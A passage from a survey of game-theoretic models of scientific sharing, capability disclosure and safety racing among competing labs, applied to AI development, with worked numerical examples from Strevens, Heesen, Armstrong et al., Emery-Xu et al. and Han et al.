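Strevens considered three ways that sharing information could help. It could multiply each group's chance of success at every date, bring both groups' discoveries forward by the same amount, or shorten both groups' waiting times by the same factor. None of the three affects the race-clinching probability. For example, if sharing halves the time both groups need, the group that would have been first is still first. But sharing reduces the chance that nobody makes the discovery, and the groups can divide that gain.

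The invented numbers below illustrate this, and also what happens when one group benefits more:

| | A would succeed | B would succeed | A is first if both would | A wins | B wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 50% | 40% | 60% | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| **Sharing helps both equally** | 75% | 60% | 60% | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| **Sharing helps B more** | 55% | 80% | 40% | 29% | 62% | 9% |

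In the second row, both groups do better with sharing than without it. In the third, B learns so much from A that it becomes more likely than A to win a close race, so A would refuse to sign.

Sharing can hurt one group even if it doesn't change how likely each is to finish first when both succeed. Suppose A would succeed 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and A is first in 80 per cent of the races that both would finish. If sharing raises each group's chance of success by half, to 90 and 60 per cent, B's chance of winning falls from 21 to 17 per cent. Most of B's wins without sharing came when A failed, and A now fails only 10 per cent of the time instead of 40. A weak group therefore has reason to refuse an even-handed exchange with a strong one.

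Groups that sign the sharing contract also have an incentive to break it, because Strevens's scientists face a prisoner's dilemma. The contract therefore needs some way to punish groups that do.

### Credit for intermediate results

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists do not need a contract to share their results. Large discoveries usually consist of smaller ones that a scientist can publish separately, and if each earns enough credit, the scientist does best to publish it immediately.

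In Heesen's game, two or more scientists work through the same sequence of stages. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it, which earns her the credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones, but also lets everyone else move on to the next stage. Or she can say nothing and start on the next stage alone. Whoever completes the last stage publishes everything, and the game ends.

The time a scientist needs to finish a stage is random, with an average of 1/λ, where λ is her speed. The chance that it takes longer than *t* is e^(−λt). This exponential distribution fits data on the output of scientists and inventors fairly well. It is memoryless, meaning that a scientist who has worked on a stage for a year without success is no closer to finishing than when she started. The distribution also makes it easy to calculate a scientist's chance of finishing first, which is her speed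 divided by the sum of everyone's speeds.

Take two labs, A and B, and two stages worth *c*₁ and *c*₂ in credit. A has just completed stage 1. In a companion report, Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, derived the condition under which A does at least as well by publishing:

(*c*₁ / *c*₂) × (*b*₁ / *b*₂) ≥ *a*₂ / (*a*₂ + *b*₂)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are B's speeds on the two stages, and *a*₂ is A's speed on the second. The right side is A's chance of winning stage 2 if both labs start it at the same time.

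Suppose that each lab takes a year on average for each stage, and that stage 1 is worth 1 and stage 2 is worth 4. If A publishes, it gets 1 for certain and has an even chance of winning the 4, so it expects 3. If A withholds its result, it works on stage 2 while B is still on stage 1. Half the time, A finishes stage 2 first and collects all 5. The other half, B completes stage 1 and publishes it, since A already has the result and B loses nothing by claiming the credit. The two labs then compete for stage 2 on equal terms, which is worth 2 to A. On average, A gets 3.5 by withholding, half a point more than by publishing.

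With other values for the final stage, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Credit for stage 2 (stage 1 = 1) | A expects if it publishes | A expects if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |

Equal labs facing equally hard stages therefore withhold their first-stage results when the last stage is worth more than twice the first. If the last stage is worth 4 and both labs withhold, neither gains anything, because each still expects half of the total credit. But the project takes 15 months on average instead of 12, because each lab has to complete the first stage itself.

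A faster lab is also more inclined to withhold, because it is more likely to win the next stage and so has more to protect. If A is three times as fast as B at everything, A withholds once stage 2 is worth more than 4/3 times as much as stage 1. If B happens to finish stage 1 first, it withholds only if stage 2 is worth over four times as much. Laggards were also more willing to open in the race over finished models, but that result came from assumptions about who learns most from whom.

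Heesen proved that, for any number of scientists and stages, everyone publishes everything if credit per month of expected work never rises from one stage to a later one. Under this condition, called Proportional Credit, any other equilibrium leads to the same behaviour. The condition is stricter than necessary. The table shows that equal labs still share as long as the last stage earns less than double credit.

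In one version of Heesen's model, scientists need little skill at calculating. They play the game repeatedly and follow a rule called "probe and adjust": each usually repeats her last choice, occasionally tries another, and keeps the new one if it earned more than the previous round did. If Proportional Credit holds and scientists try other choices rarely enough, nearly everyone eventually shares nearly all the time. Heesen proved this instead of simulating it, but an agent-based model could use the same rule. A modeller would have to check how many rounds it takes for sharing to spread, because a scientist can publish hundreds of results in a career while a lab may make only a few decisions about major breakthroughs.

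### Why the credit condition may fail for AI labs

*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an essay that applies both models to labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), doubts that Proportional Credit would hold there. Most of the value probably comes near the end, when a system is capable enough to sell widely or give its owner a decisive advantage. If one final insight produced a sudden leap in capability, the lab that had it would take nearly everything, which would put labs in the bottom row of the table.

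AI labs do earn large sums from each generation of models, but they earn them by selling a product, which they can do without publishing how it works. Heesen's result depends on a scientist having to disclose a result to be rewarded for it. Scientists have sometimes claimed credit without disclosing what they found. In 1610, Galileo reported his observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established that he had been first without telling rivals what he had seen. A lab does much the same when it announces a test score and keeps the method private.

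Even where Heesen's condition holds, lab A in the two-lab example does better to claim credit for its result without revealing it than to publish. With both stages worth 1, A expects 1.5 from publishing and 1.25 from staying silent. If it can claim credit for stage 1 without revealing the result, it gets 1 immediately and keeps its head start on stage 2, for an expected total of 1.75. A simulation in which labs can only publish or stay silent would therefore overstate how much they share.

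Strevens raised a related objection about science itself, that journals accept finished results, so raw data and details of method can stay hidden even when every publishable stage appears in print. Heesen replies that scientists comply much less with any norm of sharing such material, so there may be little to explain, and suggests giving credit for sharing it if society wants more of it. The contract and credit accounts also differ on who should complain when a scientist withholds a result. If scientists have a contract, direct competitors should object most, because withholding cheats them. If credit explains sharing, a scientist who withholds against her own interest helps her competitors, and the protests should come from people in neighbouring fields who wanted to use the result.

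### The size of the prize

In Heesen's game, only the ratio between early and late credit matters, so doubling every reward changes nothing. The size of the prize does matter in the game that Kim and Poggi (2025) solve mathematically in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. Two firms race to develop a product, and the first to succeed takes a fixed prize. Each can work with existing technology or spend time looking for a faster one, just as some vaccine makers used established methods while others worked on messenger RNA. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or conceal it.

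Licensing brings in a fee, and the product arrives sooner because both firms then use the better technology. But the rival also learns from the patent that it is behind. If it still believed the race was even, it might keep looking for the new technology. Once it knows otherwise, it may do better to drop that search and rush out a product with the old technology. It can therefore refuse a high licence fee, so the patent holder earns less from disclosure.

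A firm that hides its discovery risks losing the right to use it if a rival finds and patents the same thing. Some legal systems reduce this risk by letting a firm that was already using an invention continue to do so. Kim and Poggi find that when this protection is strong, firms conceal their discoveries if the prize is very large, but patent and license them if it is moderate. If the prize is too small, they do no research. Raising the prize therefore speeds up innovation at first, but slows it past some point.

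Much of the knowledge that AI labs might share falls outside this bargain, because a lab that simply publishes a training method collects no fee. Without the fee, disclosure loses its main reward in the model but keeps its drawback, so labs should be, if anything, more secretive than Kim and Poggi's firms. Their result is that secrecy can grow with the value of winning even if the division of credit between stages stays the same, which supports the essay's conclusion about AGI by a separate route.

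### Researchers who can leave the race

In both games, everyone stays in the race until it ends. In the model in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), scientists decide whether to enter at all, and sharing partial results can then delay a solution.

Each scientist has some "scientific capital", meaning ability and resources. Her chance of solving the problem first is her share of the participants' total capital. Taking part has a fixed cost and takes time from other work. Who is already working on a problem therefore affects who joins. In one example, Alice, a famous scholar, has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The solution is worth 20, lost work costs the participants 5 in total on average, and entry costs 4 each. If Alice and Bob take part, Bob expects 15 × 5/15 − 4 = 1. Carol would expect 15 × 4/19 − 4, a loss of about 0.8, so she stays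 out. Alice and Carol can also form an equilibrium in which Bob stays out, but the equilibrium with Alice and Bob is more robust to mistakes.

The option to publish partial results can change whether scientists finish a problem. Suppose a problem has an easy first stage, which means giving up other work worth 1 on average, and a hard second stage, which means giving up other work worth 4. If scientists can publish only the complete solution, for a reward of 20, anyone who has finished the easy stage will continue, because 20 is more than the 4 they give up. But if they can publish the first stage separately and it earns 17 of the 20, only 3 is left for the hard stage. That is less than the 4 they would give up, so everyone goes back to other work and the problem stays unsolved.

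These invented rewards satisfy Heesen's condition, which allows early stages to earn more than their difficulty warrants. A funder who paid generously for early findings to encourage openness could therefore get plenty of sharing but no final result. AI labs seem unlikely to abandon the race to the frontier for lack of credit, but the problem could well affect safety research, where researchers may get most of the recognition for the first paper on a new method and little for making the method dependable.

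### Sharing only safety results

*Openness Norms in AGI Development* uses Strevens's model to argue that labs unwilling to share everything might still share results about safety. A lab objects to a sharing contract when it expects the contract to reduce its chance of winning. Leaders of successful labs tend to think they are ahead and would give more than they got. Sharing results that bear only on safety should not change any lab's chance of winning, so as long as each lab cares at all about safety, every lab gains by signing a pledge to share them. The same incentives would keep capability results private, which the essay describes as an advantage because sharing them would speed up AI development.

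The argument works for a finding that makes systems safer and does nothing else. Many findings do both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into useful products. A lab with a finding like that gains from sharing it only if

(reduction in the risk of disaster) × (the lab's loss in a disaster) > (reduction in its chance of winning) × (value of winning)

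Suppose winning is worth 100 to the lab and sharing a finding would lower its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 5. If sharing also cuts the risk of disaster by 2 points, the lab shares when it values its own loss in a disaster at more than 250. Sharing a pure safety finding doesn't lower the lab's chance of winning, so the essay needs only "strictly positive concern". If the finding is useful for both safety and capabilities, the lab has to care a good deal, and more so when the prize is larger. In a mutual pledge, results received from others offset part of the expected loss, though less so for a leader that has more to give.

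Publishing even a pure safety finding can change which lab wins. Suppose two labs, A and B, will not release a powerful system until they can control it, which takes six months of work. A is three months ahead in capability and has finished this work, while B has not started, so A leads by nine months in total. If A publishes its method and B can use it immediately, the lead drops to three months. Suppose instead that B is reckless and would release its system without any controls. A then loses none of its lead by publishing, and B's system may become safer if the method is easy enough for B to bother using. A lab therefore gives up more of its lead by publishing when its rivals are careful than when they are reckless.

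Better safety techniques may also change how much risk a rival takes. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a game-theoretic model of technology races between states, a state that can reduce a technology's risk may deploy it when it would otherwise have waited, which offsets some of the safety gain. A simulation should therefore let labs revise their release dates after they receive a safety result, instead of just subtracting a fixed amount from the risk.

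Someone must also decide what counts as a safety result. A lab that wants to withhold a finding can call it a capability result, and outsiders cannot check a finding they have never seen. The essay accepts that labs might break the pledge when a safety result would help a competitor, and suggests binding public statements as one way to enforce it.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

In the work discussed so far, labs that receive knowledge give at most other knowledge in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines a trade in which a leader shares some of its technology and, in return, a laggard stops trying to reach the most dangerous kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty that forbids most of them to build nuclear weapons.

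Their model has two states. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady income, and a state earns more from those its rival lacks. Each new discovery at the frontier also has some chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting penalty.

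Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently. This threat, known in game theory as a grim trigger, allows the agreement to hold without any outside authority.

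Stafford and Trager solved part of the model mathematically and computed the rest. In one of their cases, each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one, and losing the race costs four times as much per period as winning it brings. The result depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

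| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would agree | Race |
| 2 | Would agree | Would agree | Sharing and restraint |
| 3 or more | Would agree | Prefers to race | Race |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which a leader and a laggard can agree on a deal to prevent a race only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. One that is far behind would gladly accept a deal, but the leader no longer sees it as enough of a threat to offer one. The effect does not occur everywhere in the model. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal when ordinary discoveries are worth little, but no gap is wide enough to prevent a race when they are worth a lot.

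High stakes encourage sharing in Stafford and Trager's model but secrecy in Kim and Poggi's. If Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from four to one in the same case, the leader refuses to share at every gap, because it has little to lose from a race. Disclosure earns Kim and Poggi's firm a licence fee from a rival that keeps racing, while here it takes the rival out of the race, which is worth more to the leader the worse it would be to lose.

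The leader could instead pay the laggard in money, which works in some cases, including a few where sharing technology does not. But a laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this and may race while it still has a chance. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so its threat remains credible and the leader goes on sharing. The deal can also survive some cheating. Stafford and Trager found cases where it holds even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and others where the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

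Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, though about forty could build them. The evidence that this bargain kept the number low is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons, and security guarantees from allies also kept countries from seeking them.

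The comparison with AI is weakest where the treaty separates permitted from forbidden technology. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but the research that improves an ordinary AI product may be the same research that leads to a transformative one. A laggard that stopped all such research would have to depend on what the leader shared. The model also has only two players. If a third lab were close behind, the leader would have to offer both rivals something in exchange for restraint, and each rival would know that holding back might only let the other get ahead.

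The trade would be even harder if other labs published their work. A leader can offer only knowledge that the laggard cannot get for free, and every paper or model that another lab publishes leaves the leader with less to offer. Free knowledge also moves laggards closer to the front, possibly so close that they would rather race than accept the trade. The agent-based model does not convert a gap of two discoveries into months, so it cannot show whether the gap of a few months between the best open-weight and closed AI models is already too small for laggards to accept.

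## What labs know about each other's progress

A lab can reveal how far along it is without publishing anything a rival could build on, for example by announcing a test score. Bostrom's mixed view of this kind of openness rested partly on models of AI races, including one he had helped build. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out mathematically how labs would race if they knew nothing, something or everything about one another's capabilities. They found that more knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous. Later models suggest that this effect depends on how much luck the race involves, and on whether labs can believe what they hear and respond to it.

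### The original race

Each lab first draws a capability *x* at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. One point of capability raises a lab's score as much as going from every precaution to none, so when µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

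A lab's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *h* if a rival's system works. The term *h* is the hostility between labs, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When *h* is 0, a lab does not care who wins, and when *h* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the lab as a disaster.

With *n* labs, the equilibrium levels of safety are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

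| What the labs know | Safety in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | Every lab chooses µ / (*hn*) |
| Only their own capability | A lab with capability *x* chooses *x* / (*hn* − *h* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses Δ / *h*, where Δ is its lead over the second lab |

The last formula comes from the second lab's choice. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it could expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *h*)*s*. The leader can choose any safety level at which overtaking is no better for the second lab, and the highest such level is Δ/*h*. With hostility at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

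Averaged over all the capabilities that two labs might draw, the risk of disaster with hostility at 1 is:

| µ | Labs know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Labs are safest when they don't know their own capability, because they can't tell when cutting corners would change who wins. At µ = 2, reducing safety by 0.1 raises a lab's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. It also makes the lab's system 10 percentage points less likely to work, which matters in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the lab keeps all its precautions.

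A lab that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Such a lab can win only if every other lab is weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When all capabilities are known, even a strong leader takes risks if the second lab is close behind, which happens much more often. With less hostility and a small µ, the risk can instead be higher when each lab knows only its own capability. At *h* = 0.5 and µ = 1, it is 56 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when all capabilities are known.

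Adding labs usually raises the risk. With hostility *h* = 1 and µ = 2, going from two labs to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent when all capabilities are known, and from 0 to 60 per cent when labs know nothing. The exception is when each lab knows only its own capability and µ is large. At *h* = 0.5, the same increase in labs raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent if µ is 2, but lowers it slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, if µ is 4. It falls because only weak labs take risks in this case, and a weak lab is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

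Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the model's no-information condition, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Today's labs can compare their released models on public tests, so the other two conditions, in which teams know their own capability or every team's, are probably more relevant.

### Adding luck

In this race the lab with the highest score always wins, so the smallest lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two competitors win by luck. If *k* is a lab's capability minus its safety, lab A beats lab B with probability

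P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*_A − *k*_B)))

The parameter *m*, decisiveness, determines how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 each lab wins half the time whatever it does, and as *m* grows without limit the formula approaches the original race. If A leads by 0.3, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57 per cent, when *m* = 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 95 per cent, when *m* = 10. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of curve but with a parameter for technological uncertainty, in effect the inverse of decisiveness.

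Decisiveness (*m*) affects whether a lab gains by reducing safety. If two equal labs both keep every precaution and hostility is 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9, its expected payoff falls to 0.52 when *m* is 1, because it gives up a tenth of its safety for a slightly better chance of winning. When *m* is 10, its expected payoff rises to 0.68 instead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solved most of the game mathematically and used a computer for the case where both capabilities are known. Their main comparison has hostility at 0.9 and µ at 1.44:

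- At low decisiveness, both labs keep every precaution, whatever they know.
- At middling levels, the race is most dangerous when each lab knows only its own capability.
- Above *m* = 6, it is most dangerous when both capabilities are known.

A race in which labs know nothing is never more dangerous than one in which each lab knows only its own capability. Disclosing capabilities therefore increases the danger only in highly decisive races, and the increase can be small. As *m* grows without limit, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply again, and at these settings they give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not the labs know each other's capabilities. With µ at 4 and hostility at 1, as in the earlier table, disclosure nearly triples the risk.

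A lab in a real race may not know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that this decisiveness, *m*, is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident researchers are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and the country greatly increased its spending. If AI follows the same course, disclosure could be helpful at first and harmful near the end. In the game, however, *m* is fixed and everyone knows its value.

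### Close rivals and distant ones

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the change with two opposing effects of disclosure. Labs that learn they are far apart compete less, while labs that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Solving their equations for particular gaps, with hostility at 0.9, gives these risks of disaster when both labs know the gap:

| Decisiveness *m* | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
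|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |

In the last two rows, a wide gap lowers the overall risk, but only because the leader becomes more careful and usually wins. At *m* = 5, the leader's safety rises from 0.44 with no gap to 0.69 with a gap of 0.5 and to 1 with a gap of 1, while the laggard's falls from 0.44 to 0.36 and then 0.34.

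At *m* = 2, two equal labs take no risks, but a laggard does because it has less to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a similar warning, using a game in which competitors acquire knowledge over time and decide when to deploy. A laggard with little chance of winning holds back, but when hostility is high, a fairly capable laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up. The paper compares the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may be unwilling to risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but those only somewhat behind can win only by taking a short cut.

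*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A simulation in which labs that are behind relax as soon as they learn the size of the gap would therefore probably understate the risks of disclosure.

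### When losing labs also cause accidents

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered, but a lab that ends up losing may still run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this by making overall safety a weighted average:

overall safety = γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

At γ = 1 only the winner matters, and at γ = 0.5 both labs matter equally. Lowering γ makes the race more dangerous, whatever the labs know about each other's progress.

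The reason is a moral hazard, meaning that someone takes less care because others bear part of the cost. When γ is 0.5, half the benefit of a lab's precautions goes to its rival if the rival wins, and a hostile lab places little value on making its rival's victory safe. If the labs know nothing about capabilities and hostility is 0.9, the formula multiplies the safety each lab chooses by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *h*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

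so labs that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 choose 0.44.

Weak labs, however, become more careful unless hostility is at its maximum, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. The moral hazard outweighs this effect, partly because fairly capable labs become the riskiest and are more likely to win than weak ones. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable labs and encourage them not to neglect safety, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

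### Reports that may be false

In these games, labs either know a rival's capability or do not. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out labs that choose what to reveal, but their equations can show what a lab would gain by lying. Suppose two labs are in fact equal, with *m* at 5 and hostility at 0.9. Lab A makes a claim about its position, lab B believes it, and A then chooses its safety knowing the truth:

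| A's claim | B's safety | A's safety | Risk of disaster | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are level (true) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.24 |
| We are 1 point ahead | 0.34 | 0.39 | 64% | 0.19 |
| We are 1 point behind | 1.00 | 0.81 | 14% | 0.61 |

If lab A boasts about its progress, lab B takes more risks, which also hurts A. Pretending to be behind makes B careful and gives A a good chance of overtaking it. A would want B to be careful even if A really were ahead, so it would claim to be behind either way, and B has no reason to believe the claim.

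Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean claims that anyone can freely make and nobody can check. The economist Sandeep Baliga, quoted in *Cheap talk and nukes* (2010), says such talk is useless when every kind of speaker wants the same reaction from the listener. Unverifiable capability reports in this game are useless for that reason, so each lab still knows only its own capability, which is the most dangerous of the three conditions when decisiveness is middling.

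In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a boast that backfired, declaring that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But the Air Force did believe in a large Soviet lead, and the boast in the example above is harmful because B believes it.

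The game leaves out some of the reasons real labs have to exaggerate their progress, such as attracting customers, investors and staff. A lab may also hope to discourage a rival into dropping out. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) found that a firm benefits from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. The labs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' game cannot drop out, so a rival cannot deter them this way.

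A lab could also refuse to say anything. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have developed weapons of mass destruction and can turn away inspectors. Ambiguity partly replaces real weapons, because a country that others think might be armed has less need to arm. But it also hides information that a larger power needs, which can lead to harmful mistakes.

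Inspections or penalties could make reports more believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways to check whether large-scale AI development follows agreed rules, and warns that simple checks would miss systems a developer runs without making them public. Promises about future conduct are harder to verify. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If an aggressive government would gain more than it would lose by breaking such a promise, it can pretend to be restrained until it has the technology. The potential gain is so large that ordinary reputational damage might not deter it.

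A simulation should therefore record three things separately for each lab: what it has achieved, what it has announced, and what its rivals believe.

### True reports that reveal too much

Even a report that rivals can verify may have unwanted effects. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, solved a game in which a lab finds proof of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes the proof, defenders can prepare, and its rival learns that the danger is real, which is a reason for caution. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so the proof also suggests that the lab is well advanced, which may lead the rival to speed up.

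Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Competitors could learn from the announcement what Anthropic was able to build, although Ding acknowledges that public records do not show whether any changed their plans.

Advanced labs lose more if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often than other labs. With the numbers Ding assumes, 18 per cent of advanced labs with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. A larger benefit from publishing leads to more warnings, but also makes the rival speed up more often. If the benefit rises from 4 to 7, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings increase the risk overall.

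When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders at the lower reward, the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Some advanced labs use the channel instead of publishing, and the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. This complicates the case for a pledge to publish safety results, because a result can reveal how advanced the lab is even if it contains nothing useful for building a better system.

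### When labs can respond to what they see

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each lab chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot agree to slow down only if the others do too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) solved a continuing game in which two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm can keep pace with safety knowledge or race, and a firm that sees its rival racing can race in return.

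In one version, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a time *L*, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. If *g* is 0.5 and capabilities stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, regardless of the delay. If the risk is moderate, they can sustain one only when the delay is short enough, and if it is high enough, they can sustain one regardless of the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by revealing progress before deployment.

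Knowing a rival's progress supports restraint here, but usually undermines it in the original race. A simulation in which labs choose their safety level only once would not show this benefit of transparency.

Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent. If news of a rival's stop travels slowly, the firms may never stop, because stopping first does not make the other stop in time. But faster news can do harm when each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both firms might stop early if news is slow. With somewhat faster news, each prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so early stopping is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only when news travels fast enough for each firm to expect a prompt response.

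## How safe and unsafe conduct spreads among competing labs

In most of the games so far, each lab knows the payoffs and calculates its best choice. A real lab may know much less and simply copy what seems to be working for a rival. Since 2019, the computer scientist The Anh Han and collaborators have modelled AI races in which labs copy each other in this way when deciding how much care to take over safety. None of these models includes a choice between open and closed release, but their method is the closest in the literature to an agent-based model of competing AI labs, and it could be extended to openness.

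### Copying what works

The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how inherited behaviour spreads. Each member of a population follows a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Applied to labs, the process repeats three steps:

1. Each lab races against others and receives a payoff.
2. A randomly chosen lab compares its payoff with that of another lab and may copy the other's strategy.
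3. Occasionally a lab ignores the payoffs and switches to a random strategy, which modellers call a mutation.

The second step needs an imitation rule. Han's group uses the Fermi rule, under which lab A copies lab B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(B's payoff − A's payoff)))

The parameter β, the intensity of selection, determines how strongly payoffs affect whether lab A copies lab B. If β is 1 and B earns 1 more than A, A copies B with probability 0.73. If they earn the same, the probability is 0.5, and if B earns 1 less, it is 0.27, so labs sometimes copy a rival that is doing worse. If β is 0.1, B must earn 10 more for the probability to reach 0.73. If β is 0, the probability is 0.5 regardless of payoffs.

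Without mutations, one strategy eventually takes over permanently. If mutations are rare, the labs all follow the same strategy for long periods and occasionally switch to another. Modellers can calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy, and in these papers a strategy "wins" if the population spends most of its time on it.

### A race between safe and unsafe labs

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to labs that race in pairs. A safe lab pays a cost *c* for precautions and advances one step per round, while an unsafe lab pays nothing and advances *s* steps. In each round the two labs divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which they split if they finish together. With probability *p*, an unsafe lab suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

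In their main example *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. Each lab's payoff is its average per round. If *p* is 60 per cent and nobody detects unsafe conduct, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe lab earns** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe lab earns** | 61 | 31 |

Two safe labs each earn 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market. Two unsafe labs finish in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 75 per round to each of them. The market adds 2, but each lab has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the 77, so it earns about 31 per round on average.

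This is a prisoner's dilemma, and copying leads labs to act unsafely just as calculating their own payoffs would. With 100 labs and β at 0.1, the equations imply that a single unsafe lab among 99 safe ones converts the whole population about 65 per cent of the time, while a single safe lab among 99 unsafe ones has practically no chance of doing so.

Other levels of risk give different results. Han and colleagues derived two boundaries mathematically, assuming that the prize is much larger than everything else:

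| Risk of disaster *p* | With *s* = 1.5 | Conduct that spreads | Conduct that would earn the labs more |
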